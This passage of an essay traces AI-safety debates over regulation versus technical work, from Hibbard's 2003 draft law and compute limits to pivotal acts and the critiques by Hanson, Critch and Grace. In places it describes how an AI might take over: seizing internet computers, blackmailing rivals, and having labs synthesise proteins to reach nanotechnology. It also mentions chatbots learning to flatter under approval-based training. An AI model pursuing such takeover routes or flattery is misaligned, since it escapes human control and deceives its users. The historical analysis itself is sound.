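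Hibbard sent a draft on 29 May, warning that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement and that professionals would need to improve it. His one-sentence rule required any machine that learns and can perform at least N operations a second to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value, meaning the only thing it starts out trying to obtain. Experts on behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would learn to produce it. Hibbard guessed that N should be about 10¹⁵, which would leave out most software but include anything much more intelligent than a person. The rule would mostly not apply to weather models, because they do not learn, and anyone with a harmless learning system above the limit could apply for an exemption and accept inspection.

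He offered two ways to enforce it. In the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines, using private contractors and perhaps pursuing several competing designs. In the looser version, private projects could also get licences, but inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to prove compliance. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the reviews in both versions.

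To catch illegal projects, Hibbard wanted to watch chips and people. He pointed out that only a few factories make the chips that many firms use. The computer industry was then planning to build copyright protection into every processor, and Hibbard opposed that plan but borrowed its mechanism. Powerful chips would detect when someone had joined many of them together to work on one problem, and would stop working without an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the government could restrict the strongest chips to certified computing centres. Police could also recruit informers, since ambitious projects need many staff, who can quarrel or take bribes. Treaties would forbid military use of learning machines above the limit, and international bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would coordinate the inspections.

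Hibbard listed ways the plan could fail. Some new technology might let anyone with $100 million build a far faster computer. Goertzel's own project might reach human-level intelligence on a machine ten thousand times below the limit. Or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire a team of geniuses. This last example exposed a real gap in the draft. A PlayStation 2 performed about 6 × 10⁹ operations a second, so a million of them would on paper have reached about six times N. But the draft's chip controls started at 10¹¹ or 10¹² operations a second, so each chip would have been far too weak to be covered.

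Yudkowsky objected that an AI whose goal was to see signs of happiness could get them from a drug, or from "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". It would seem to work until it was strong enough to replace people with mannequins, then do so without warning. Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would learn to connect happiness with family, food, freedom, friends and useful work. He said the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that nothing in his model of the world suggested replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

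Hibbard and Yudkowsky were still arguing about this years later. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky imagined a machine that could control the galaxy but couldn't tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky quoted a similar protest in *Magical Categories* (2008) and stood by his example. His side has held up better. A machine may know that a mannequin is not a person and still prefer the mannequin, if training gave it a goal that mannequins satisfy. Companies now train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people approve of, and some chatbots have learned to flatter.

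Yudkowsky had asked for a rule that a government could enforce, but the parts of his reply that Hibbard kept do not mention the chips, the licences or the inspectors. Instead he wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy," and called Congress dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He added that he was not inclined to try to pass regulations, but that if he were, he would prohibit Hibbard's kind of learning system as invariably fatal. That was a specific regulation, and no harder to enforce than Hibbard's. Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would make AI safe by eliminating the intelligence.

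### The draft and later proposals

Hibbard's number dated badly. A machine running at 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. The European Union's AI Act, a recent law, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk when its training took more than 10²⁵, about 3,900 times as many. Hibbard's machine would need more than 300 years to get there. In 2003 the limit was far beyond any existing computer, and he illustrated the kind of place where AI would appear with a facility running at 4 × 10¹³. A supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ in 2008. Nvidia's H100, a chip that the company introduced in 2022, performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used to train AI. (In the more precise arithmetic by which people rank supercomputers, it is about 30 times slower.)

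| Machine or limit | Operations per second | Multiple of Hibbard's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Facility Hibbard pointed to, 2003 | 4 × 10¹³ | 0.04 |
| Hibbard's limit, 2003 | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| One Nvidia H100, 2022 | about 10¹⁵ | about 1 |
| Limit in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 2025 | about 10¹⁶ | about 10 |
| American reporting threshold for computing clusters, 2023 (since revoked) | 10²⁰ | 100,000 |

The fourth row refers to a proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be able to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips perform on the order of 10¹⁶ operations a second. Hibbard's limit is absurdly low compared with the European law's, but it is only about ten times lower than the one suggested by Yudkowsky, who dismissed Hibbard's draft.

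The enforcement plan has held up much better than the number. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. That year Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, described how chips could keep records that would let inspectors check who had trained what. Other researchers have since proposed chips that stop working without a valid licence. These plans rely, as Hibbard's did, on the fact that very few factories can make the best chips. Yudkowsky's 2001 argument about the hacker in the basement did not account for that bottleneck.

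He had even accepted the main premise of such plans. On 10 May 2003 he agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because people with enough computing power might build an AI by brute force without knowing what they were doing. A limit on computing power addresses this danger directly, and officials could enforce it by counting chips, without understanding Friendliness. His best argument against regulation, that no inspector could verify a machine's goals, therefore applies to Hibbard's happiness clause but not to a limit on computing power.

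Yudkowsky's remaining argument against such a limit is the one against relinquishment, that somebody outside the agreement will build the machine. Hibbard never had a complete answer to it, and neither do today's campaigners. The record on nuclear weapons, Yudkowsky's test case, is mixed. The world has not given them up, but after eight decades only nine countries have them. Reducing many potential builders to nine would be a great success for most treaties, but it would be useless against a technology with which a single builder could cause a disaster.

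### The distrust after 2003

Hibbard raised the issue again before the first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford in May 2006. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he wanted to know what besides government action would enforce the Institute's design. Hughes, writing to the Extropians' list the same day, strongly agreed that discussions of superintelligence had given regulation too little attention.

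By 2010 the Institute had softened its language about restricting AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky had called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote only that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce, because of AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it gives. They said the Institute concentrated on Friendly AI because of this difficulty and the benefits themselves. They also thought that the first AI able to do AI research might reach superintelligence faster than policy-makers could respond. Yet they wrote that society as a whole ultimately deals with major technological risks. The subjects they hoped others would study included international cooperation and ways to avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win, but they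 did not call for a campaign.

Yudkowsky developed his distrust into a more general theory in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book about why institutions leave obvious improvements undone. He found three usual causes: the people who make the decision may gain nothing by getting it right, they may have no reliable way to learn what somebody else already knows, or a system may be broken in several places at once, so that nobody can repair it alone. One of his examples was intravenous feeding for babies whose intestines do not work. The standard American formula used soybean oil, which could damage their livers, while a fish-oil formula available in Europe appeared to be much safer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved the European product, and no official had much to gain from hurrying. The agency approved it in 2018.

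A reader of the book would expect AI law to fail for all three reasons. Legislators would get little credit for preventing a disaster that voters had never seen, they could not tell good experts from bad ones, and a country that acted alone would fall behind. But under the theory, the outcome depends on the incentives in each case. It does not support the view that governments fail at everything, and it allows that frightened voters could change what legislators gain.

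The community watched health agencies respond to the pandemic week by week. The Centers for Disease Control sent American laboratories faulty tests in February 2020, and the FDA's rules kept many of them from using their own until the end of that month. Officials told the public not to wear masks and reversed themselves in April. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January, but Americans outside trials could not get any vaccine until December. Many rationalists wanted the government to let researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines sooner, but American regulators never did. For readers of Mowshowitz's weekly posts, these were failures on a problem that, unlike AI risk, was visible, urgent and well understood.

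Soares, then MIRI's executive director, applied the lesson to AI in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (October 2022). As practice for AI, he had advised effective altruists in early 2021 to try to get governments to sensibly handle the risks of gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous or more contagious in order to study it. He thought this was far easier than regulating AI, since a handful of researchers wanted to do the work, often with public money, and no large industry depended on it. In the essay, he judged that the effort had achieved almost nothing, and argued that if a pandemic that killed millions could not produce a ban, a frightening accident with AI would not produce one either.

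The comparison is good because Soares chose the easier case. But Covid was an ambiguous warning about laboratories, because scientists and intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the virus came from one, and defenders of the research said it helped prevent pandemics. The longer record is also less bleak, since the United States paused funding for some of this work from 2014 to 2017, without a pandemic to prompt it, and President Trump ordered new limits on federal funding in May 2025. Those steps fall far short of a global ban, and the second came five years after the pandemic began.

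The rest of the Covid record is also mixed. In March 2020 governments closed schools, borders and much of their economies within weeks, which few people would have predicted in January. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for vaccine production before trials had finished, helped to deliver vaccines in under a year, a process that had usually taken many years. Governments often acted clumsily, but they could act fast and on a vast scale.

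Many of the failures that angered rationalists most were failures to permit things. The FDA held back tests, trials and vaccines because officials fear blame for approving something harmful more than for delaying something useful. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted a good AI to arrive quickly, before nanotechnology and before reckless competitors, and an agency with that habit would have been a disaster for his plan. People who want nobody to build a superintelligent machine should find the habit much less troubling. Hibbard came close to making this point in 2003, when he offered nuclear power as a model and noted that Americans had stopped building new plants because they doubted its safety.

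## Why they expected a small technical team to decide the outcome

The fullest case for expecting a handful of programmers to do better than governments is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an academic survey of disasters that could strike the whole world. Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing such risks by how many people have to cooperate.

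### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

A unanimous strategy fails if one person or a small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations, to act in a particular way. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to get a specific task done.

Yudkowsky said unanimous strategies were unworkable, though people proposed them anyway. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes work for people who have decades to spare. Campaigners must build a movement, make it a recognized force in public policy and defeat opposing factions, and much of this depends on luck and on whether the public is ready to listen. He warned that history books mostly cover the movements that had an effect and leave out the far larger number that came to nothing. He told anyone unwilling to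 devote a whole life to such a campaign not to bother, and added that one person's lifetime of work would not be enough either.

Yudkowsky preferred local strategies because he thought a hundred million dollars, though hard to raise, was vastly easier to get than a global political change, which was not impossible. This comparison makes the local strategy look easier than it was, because it sets a means against a result. The money would still have to produce a Friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one, and Yudkowsky doubted that money alone could do this. Later in the chapter, he predicted that if the Gates Foundation offered a large grant for Friendly AI, scientists would immediately rewrite their proposals to look relevant. He also feared that spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project would mostly add noise at such an early stage. A hundred million dollars was also a thousand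 times the most that Thiel had offered to match in the winter of 2005–06.

Yudkowsky applied the same classification to technology in general. He argued that speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and halting one usually takes an impossible unanimous strategy. This gave him a more general argument for the selective support he had preferred in 2001.

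But a ban is a unanimous strategy only if almost anyone can break it. Yudkowsky thought almost anyone could, because computers were already in watches, phones and dishwashers, and their owners lacked only the knowledge to build a dangerous AI. As in 2001, he did not allow for how few factories can make the best chips, which brings a ban closer to a majoritarian strategy. He said he would not argue for rules on supercomputers. He would not spend much effort fighting them either, because he did not expect the builders of a Friendly AI to need supercomputers.

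### The first-mover effect

On this account, which strategy can work depends on what the first powerful AI can do. Yudkowsky regarded this as a fact about the design of minds, something people can no more choose than the speed of light. His chapter pairs each possible situation with two assumptions.

| Strategy that fits | Assumptions about powerful AI |
|---|---|
| Majoritarian | The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones |
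| Easy local | The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and a single Friendly AI working with human institutions can hold off any number of unfriendly ones |
| Difficult local | The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and can keep people safe from later AIs if it is Friendly |
| Unanimous | One AI can wipe out humanity whatever the Friendly AIs do, and no AI can stop researchers from building more |

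Yudkowsky compared the majoritarian case to the world before nuclear weapons, when people who refused to cooperate could do only limited damage. He thought legislation could help in that case, perhaps by making researchers publish their plans for keeping an AI Friendly or by penalising those whose AIs did harm. Some mistakes would get through, but most AIs would be safe, and that might be enough. Five years earlier he had challenged Hibbard to name one useful regulation, and he now suggested two himself, though for a situation he considered unlikely. In the unanimous case, he thought humanity was doomed because someone would eventually fail to cooperate, just as anyone who keeps dealing cards from a pack will eventually turn up the ace of clubs.

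He expected the difficult local case and called its central feature the first-mover effect, meaning that the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some key threshold. For example, an AI might start improving itself and reach superintelligence within weeks, before any other project got that far. One AI might invent nanotechnology six hours before its closest rival and use it to shut the rival down. Or the first AI to take over the internet's computers might keep the others out and then hold back competing projects through blackmail, economic power or secret operations. His example from the past was *Homo sapiens*, which crossed the thresholds before chimpanzees, a very close relative by evolutionary standards, and ended up with all the technology.

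A first mover needs a lead that its rivals cannot close, and Yudkowsky had several reasons to expect one. He argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks large to people but is tiny on a scale that starts with an amoeba, so an AI could cross it quickly. Human ancestors made a sharp jump in ability without a matching jump in selection pressure. An AI could also take over much more hardware as soon as it was clever enough to use it.

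His last reason was an analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement sets off a series of about 1,700 in total, and then the series dies out. If the average is 1.0006, the improvements keep multiplying for as long as the AI can find more to make. The two averages differ by only about a tenth of one per cent, so a project that looked ordinary one month could enter runaway self-improvement the next. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knew the average for an AI, or whether it would stay constant as the easy improvements ran out.

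He also estimated how fast such a mind might act. A brain could physically run a million times faster than a human one, and at that speed it would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He imagined it designing proteins, emailing the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and persuading someone to mix the vials that came back. This might give it a primitive form of nanotechnology in about a week. He stressed that the plan was only a route he had thought of himself.

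Some sympathetic readers doubted the chapter's claims about speed. A review on the personal blog Bayesian Investor, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), called them implausible, though it also called the chapter probably the most important in the book. It argued that the chapter's case needs only an important first-mover advantage, which depends weakly on speed. That is right about who wins, but speed still matters a great deal to a government, because officials would have five years to inspect, regulate or seize a project that took five years to pull ahead of its rivals.

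### Technical work as the safe bet

Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely but admitted that he could not calculate the odds, so he wanted a strategy that would not leave people worse off if no jump came. He believed technical preparation was such a strategy, because an AI design that stays Friendly through a sudden jump should also stay Friendly through slow growth. If progress turned out to be gradual, he thought it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AIs Friendly. But he thought a plan made for slow growth would fail catastrophically in a jump.

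His argument fits in a small table, with his warning about how long movements take in the last cell.

| | Sharp progress | Gradual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Technical effort | Essential, because the first AI must be Friendly | Useful, because other builders can copy a design that works |
| Political effort | Too slow to matter | Useful, if the campaign began decades earlier |

Technical effort helps whether AI progress is sudden or gradual, so it looks like the safe choice. But the switch to politics that he had in mind can't be made on demand. Suppose a campaign needs twenty years, and researchers learn only five years before powerful AI arrives that progress will be gradual. A campaign started then would succeed fifteen years too late. People who want to keep the political option have to start working on it before they know whether they will need it.

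Elsewhere in the same chapter, Yudkowsky considered whether people should leave Friendly AI alone and let others find ways to make humans more intelligent, in the hope that the enhanced humans would solve the problem better. He rejected this gamble because it would fail catastrophically if enhancing people took longer than building an AI. He also feared that regulators would not approve the human experiments. A plan to take up politics later has the same weakness as the first, since building a movement may take longer than building an AI.

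The entry for political effort under sharp progress is also doubtful. A legislature can do little once a month-long takeoff has started, but it could have passed a law ten years earlier. A limit on computing power, for example, might delay the jump and give the careful team more time. Yudkowsky had another reason to reject such limits, since he argued in 2001 that restrictions hand the lead to reckless builders, but that argument does not depend on how fast an AI improves itself. Expecting a sharp takeoff was therefore a weaker reason to rule out politics than it seemed.

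In his defence, his 2001 point that a campaign achieves little until it wins still held, so an institute with a few employees had good reason to put all of them on research. Public warnings can also do damage. One participant in *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI*, a later discussion on the Alignment Forum, saw a strong case that they had brought powerful AI closer, although they had also helped to build the field of alignment and he still tended to favour them. These points justify the Institute's choice better than the same choice by a whole community, because people who could never have contributed to AI research could have started on political work.

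In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the Institute was too small to do all the research it thought necessary, and hoped to get the work going so that others would join in. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of LessWrong posts, listed forming a Friendly AI team as one of several strategies, along with raising awareness of safety and finding ways to confine an AI.

Yudkowsky's view had hardly changed by October 2013, when Karnofsky and others met MIRI's leaders to discuss its strategy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not particularly expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it." He therefore had little reason to prepare for a switch to politics. MIRI's strategy was to bring together people who could map the theoretical problems, and to find enough money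 to pay them.

### Hanson's case against a local takeoff

Robin Hanson thought the first-mover effect was unlikely. MIRI later published his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to spend millions on tools that help improve one another, and to keep the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Tools often improve one another, but he said these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

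Hanson then gave a real example, the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Few groups have ever had such a lead in such an important technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have seen modern software.

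Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. A large lead is more likely if winning once helps a competitor win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is less likely if competitors can learn from one another's work, share technical standards or buy from one another. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every alternative, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily, and he expected this to continue.

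Yudkowsky accepted the factors on Hanson's list and added some of his own. He put the most weight on what he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further progress. A better mouse speeds up a programmer's work but doesn't improve the programmer's brain, which does the hard thinking. An AI that improves its own reasoning gets better at making further improvements. He thought recursivity explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. He also expected fewer discoveries to leak between AI projects, because projects with different values would have less reason to share them than Engelbart had to share the mouse with fellow scientists. An AI that seized poorly defended computers could also defend them against other AIs, whereas any number of people can use the same good design. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have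 more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

Both men were reasoning from very few cases. Engelbart's failure is good evidence about people with better tools, but nobody had yet built the kind of machine Yudkowsky described. The rise of humans is an example of a runaway lead, but it took a very long time, and chimpanzees could not copy human inventions by reading about them. Later events were a better test of the two views.

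Hanson advised anyone who feared that one competitor would dominate the rest to promote the conditions on his list that keep leads small, including antitrust action. Yudkowsky agreed that outside limits on power could matter, noted that they would depend on monitoring and enforcement, and added binding agreements to share the gains. These are subjects for legislators, but he presented them as what other people focused on and said that he gave most of his own attention to recursion and cumulative advantage. The debate then moved on to how fast an AI could improve itself.

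### Pivotal acts and private research

Making the first AI Friendly is enough only if that AI can also deal with the ones that come after it. Yudkowsky later called the deliberate version of this step a "pivotal act", an action by the first group with a powerful, controllable AI that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one.

A pivotal act was a less demanding engineering goal than the original plan to build a Friendly AI, which had to hold good goals for all of humanity and keep them indefinitely. For a pivotal act, a team might need only a limited machine that carried out one enormous task under human control, and could leave the larger questions for later. Yudkowsky's usual example was to melt all GPUs, the graphics processors on which companies train AI. He used it to indicate how much power was required and did not think it was the best option. He said the real candidates lay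 outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people can make in public without being dismissed as extreme.

The new plan made the politics harder to ignore. In 2006 Hibbard had asked whether the Institute meant to take over the world before governments could react. A team that carried out a pivotal act would not have to govern anyone, but it would decide for everyone, without asking them, that no other company or country could build a powerful AI, and it would enforce that decision.

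The first-mover effect also gives a careful team a reason to keep secrets. In November 2018 Soares announced that most of MIRI's new research would stay private unless the organisation decided to release it. One reason was that a clearer understanding of intelligence might help other people build powerful AI sooner. He also wanted researchers to be able to pursue ideas without first worrying about whether they were safe to publish. Hanson had expected information leaks to help keep any one project from dominating, but MIRI feared they would help a careless project finish first.

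Secrecy made it hard for the group to use its work to convince officials or other scientists. When MIRI said two years later that this research push had largely failed, outsiders had seen little of what it had tried.

### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had once worked at MIRI, criticized the whole approach in *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022). He said he knew a number of people around effective altruism and the rationalist community who argued, sometimes jokingly and sometimes seriously, that a team with a safe AI should forcibly shut down every other project. He counted nonviolent methods as force too, such as hacking competitors' computers or sabotaging their hardware. He thought the arguments for this conclusion were flawed, and that holding it did harm long before anyone had such an AI.

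An institution with this plan must hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. They will find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other laboratories, which will become reluctant to help them. As the institution grows and its members know one another less well, they become suspicious of each other too, and anyone who disagrees starts to look like an outsider. If the team does build a powerful AI, people with these habits are more likely to do something rash with it. Critch was glad that the successful AI companies did not seem to share this philosophy.

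Hanson had warned of something similar in his 2008 post "Total Tech Wars". He feared that people who see a new technology as a war that one side must win completely will stop cooperating and become less tolerant of dissent. Yudkowsky thought that an AI more powerful than all others could still be Friendly if it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do. That addresses a fear about how the winner would behave, but Hanson and Critch also worried about how people would behave before anyone had won.

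In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested an alternative. He accepted that humanity might need to change course sharply, but thought many people and institutions could bring this about through separate actions. This would take more coordination, but he thought it might be more practical and would involve less extreme risks. One of his examples was an "AI immune system", in which defensive AIs would protect society from dangerous ones. According to a commenter's summary under the post, Yudkowsky replied that this example did not avoid drastic measures. The objection has some force, because a system that stopped dangerous projects would have to overrule the people who wanted to continue them.

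Other defenders of the pivotal act argued that powerful AI would destroy the world by default, and that no smooth process starting in 2022 would lead to a good future unless somebody took a major deliberate step. They thought Critch relied on general rules, such as that heroism rarely changes history, which don't help people recognize exceptions. They welcomed his idea of a pivotal process but did not want people to shun the idea of a pivotal act. Some also thought that worrying about the Overton window was part of the problem, and that people should say what they believed and accept the consequences.

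The two sides were partly answering different questions. The defenders argued that somebody may have to take a drastic step, and they may be right. Critch's point about the harm of planning one holds either way, because other laboratories can react to the plan years before the team has an AI to carry it out. They may hurry, hide their work or ask a government for protection. Neither side had much evidence, since no laboratory had come close to carrying out a pivotal act.

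People have since applied the same first-mover reasoning to governments instead of small teams of programmers. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Supporters of such a project expect the winner to gain a decisive military advantage, and some call attempts at international cooperation dangerously naive. Critch's objection is stronger here, because a rival government that expects to lose the race can do far more about it than a rival laboratory can.

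## The case that avoiding politics cost the field years

A year before he criticised pivotal acts, Andrew Critch argued in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (June 2021) that rationalists and effective altruists had become systematically biased to ignore power, and he tried to explain why. He was part of the community he was criticising. His forum profile, *Andrew Critch*, lists him as a former research fellow at MIRI and a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques to that community.

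### Critch on power

Critch had been trying to interest people in "multi-principal, multi-agent" problems, which arise when several powerful AI systems act for several owners who want different things. He found LessWrong's readers harder to persuade than conscientious AI researchers with no ties to the community. Some readers told him privately that this difference showed the topic was unimportant, or that the researchers reasoned badly. He suspected that the community had learned to avoid the topic.

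According to Critch, influential rationalists deliberately avoided the question of whose values a powerful AI would serve because they feared that companies and governments would start fighting over the answer, and he had sometimes done the same. He quoted Yudkowsky, who recalled having to defend a fragile sense of common purpose "every time some wise fool sniffed and said 'Friendly to who?'" and who partly blamed Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, for smashing it. This silence made some sense while much of the public discussion of advanced AI came from the Singularity Institute. By 2021, Critch thought, it could achieve nothing, because it would not merge OpenAI with DeepMind or make the American and Chinese governments take back what they had said about AI.

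He also described how he picked up the habit. As a graduate student between about 2010 and 2013, he would say that AI might destroy humanity, and other students would ask who got to decide how safe it should be. The question nearly always led the conversation away from extinction, so he came to resist anyone who raised it. By 2015 he had concluded that conflicts between owners could contribute to a catastrophe. When he said so, his friends resisted him as he had resisted the other students.

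Critch added *Politics is the Mind-Killer* to the list of causes. He counted 32 posts that cited it and had each scored at least 32 points on LessWrong. He granted that Yudkowsky had not told anyone to avoid politics. But he suggested that readers who doubt their own judgement may stay away from politics after reading that it makes people "go funny in the head", and so never get any practice. A community of such people would then attract others who dislike the subject. His evidence was thin, and he labelled this part observation and speculation. It included at least five people he respected who had told him they found it hard to think about topics on which their friends or colleagues disagreed with them.

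Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in the comments that Critch was mixing up studying how conflicts might play out with trying to shift the balance of power. Christiano thought the community did plenty of the first. He estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of its work concerned situations with several AIs, against fewer than 2 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. He agreed that the community mostly avoided trying to shift power, and said that he avoided it on purpose because he preferred to work on outcomes that everyone would want. Critch answered that the average AI researcher was the wrong standard. He wanted to compare the community with the people who are best at shifting power, and he thought it mostly looked down on their skills.

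Christiano's concession is more directly relevant to AI policy than his defence. Anyone who lobbies for a law that binds AI companies is trying to shift power from the companies to the state, and both men agreed that the community shied away from such efforts. Christiano also thought that rationalists and effective altruists were nearly as interested in AI governance as in technical alignment. If he was right, the aversion mainly held back advocacy, not policy research.

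### Grace on slowing AI down

Eighteen months later, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts described the same aversion in people who discussed strategy all the time. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) sketches the conversation as she had heard it over the years. Some people propose to build a godlike, perfectly good AI, work on it for fifteen years, and give up. When somebody asks whether they should instead try to stop others from building a dangerous one, they call that unrealistic because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. Grace thought they held the two plans to very different standards of ambition.

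She used "slowing down" to mean reducing the overall pace of AI, moving effort into safer kinds of work, or halting some kinds until researchers could be confident they were safe. She agreed with the LessWrong user lc that a "quasi-taboo" had surrounded the idea, but said she had seen only a small part of a large community and that people did discuss related ideas under other names. Over several months she had collected the reasons people gave her for dismissing a slowdown, and she answered most of them.

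Grace argued that people often hold back valuable technologies, in reply to the objection that nobody can. Her examples included nuclear power, human cloning and the genetic modification of human embryos, which most countries avoid without any treaty. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She added that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose, since Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

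*A country that slows down will lose the race.* Here Grace used some simple game theory. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs a country one unit, and whichever country has more weapons takes ten units from the other. Building pays whatever the rival does. She then supposed that building AI also brings a 50 per cent chance of destroying everybody, at a cost of ten units each. Her rules give these average results for a country:

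| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country builds | −6 | −1 |
| Country holds back | −10 | 0 |

The best move is now to copy the rival, so two countries that trust each other can both hold back. With her other numbers unchanged, racing is best whatever the rival does if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, and holding back is best whatever the rival does if it is above 90 per cent. She had made up the costs, and she noted that extinction is far worse than ten times the price of the research. If extinction counts as a loss of a hundred units for each side, the lower threshold falls to about 8 per cent. The upper one stays at 90 because a country whose rival is building faces the risk of extinction either way. Between the two thresholds, holding back is best in her model only if the rival does the same, and persuading both sides takes diplomacy and campaigning.

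She also built a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, a rival puts everything into speed, half of any safety work carries over to the other side, and an AI built without any safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. A country that puts all its effort into safety gives up its even chance of finishing first, but it should still do so, because losing to a rival with a half-safe AI is better than winning with an unsafe one. The result depends on her inputs, as she said, but it shows that people who thought racing was obviously right had not done the calculation.

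Grace argued that even if the whole world had to cooperate, much of that cooperation might come from shared interests. She thought people pictured a grand treaty that every government was tempted to break, but people all over the world avoid eating sand because hardly anybody wants to eat it. If powerful AI is likely to kill its own builders, good information might produce much of the cooperation needed, and separate countries could pass similar laws because their governments have similar interests.

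Many people working on AI safety had friends at the AI companies and wanted to keep their goodwill, and some called any campaign for a slowdown "defecting". Grace objected to that word. In surveys, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, so a campaign for caution would be on the side of many researchers. If people feared that the companies would punish them, she wanted them to say so rather than present the fear as a moral duty. She also argued that even if the AI-safety community could not risk annoying the companies, plenty of other people could campaign.

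Grace questioned the belief that the public would never understand AI risk. She had tried the argument on Uber drivers, her therapist and a make-up artist, who ranted at length about the dangers of advanced AI. She suspected that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals close to the AI-risk community. Her evidence was anecdotal, and she said she was not confident.

In 2022 Yudkowsky still thought, much as he had in 2001, that a delay would only postpone the end of the world. If DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he wrote, Facebook would destroy the world about a year later. Grace answered that a year is worth having, because safety research continues, international relations change, and public opinion can turn quickly, as it did in February 2020. She also pointed out that regulation and public distaste often hold technologies back for much longer than a year or two.

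She replied to the objection that regulators would not understand AI by saying that they would not need to. Clumsy rules often slow things down, usually by accident, and obstructing a field takes far less knowledge than steering it well. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that ignorant legislators would outlaw the safest designs. That is still a good argument if the goal is for a careful team to finish first, but it matters little to someone who wants every team to go slower.

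She thought two other arguments could go either way. One was that faster progress now would be smoother and therefore safer, and the other was that researchers who joined the AI companies could make them more careful. She leaned towards thinking people should try to slow AI down, but she was not certain. Her complaint was that people had dismissed the idea before thinking about it.

Grace also listed motives that people were less likely to defend. Some hoped that a good AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. Some disliked sounding like Luddites, or felt uncomfortable getting in the way of someone else's project. Others associated "slow down AI" with sabotage or terrorism, when it could mean lobbying companies to agree on when to pause a release. Several of these motives fit the community's history. People who had come through the Extropians had looked forward to the end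 of ageing since the 1990s, and their opponents were the ones who campaigned against new technologies.

### The question of 2023

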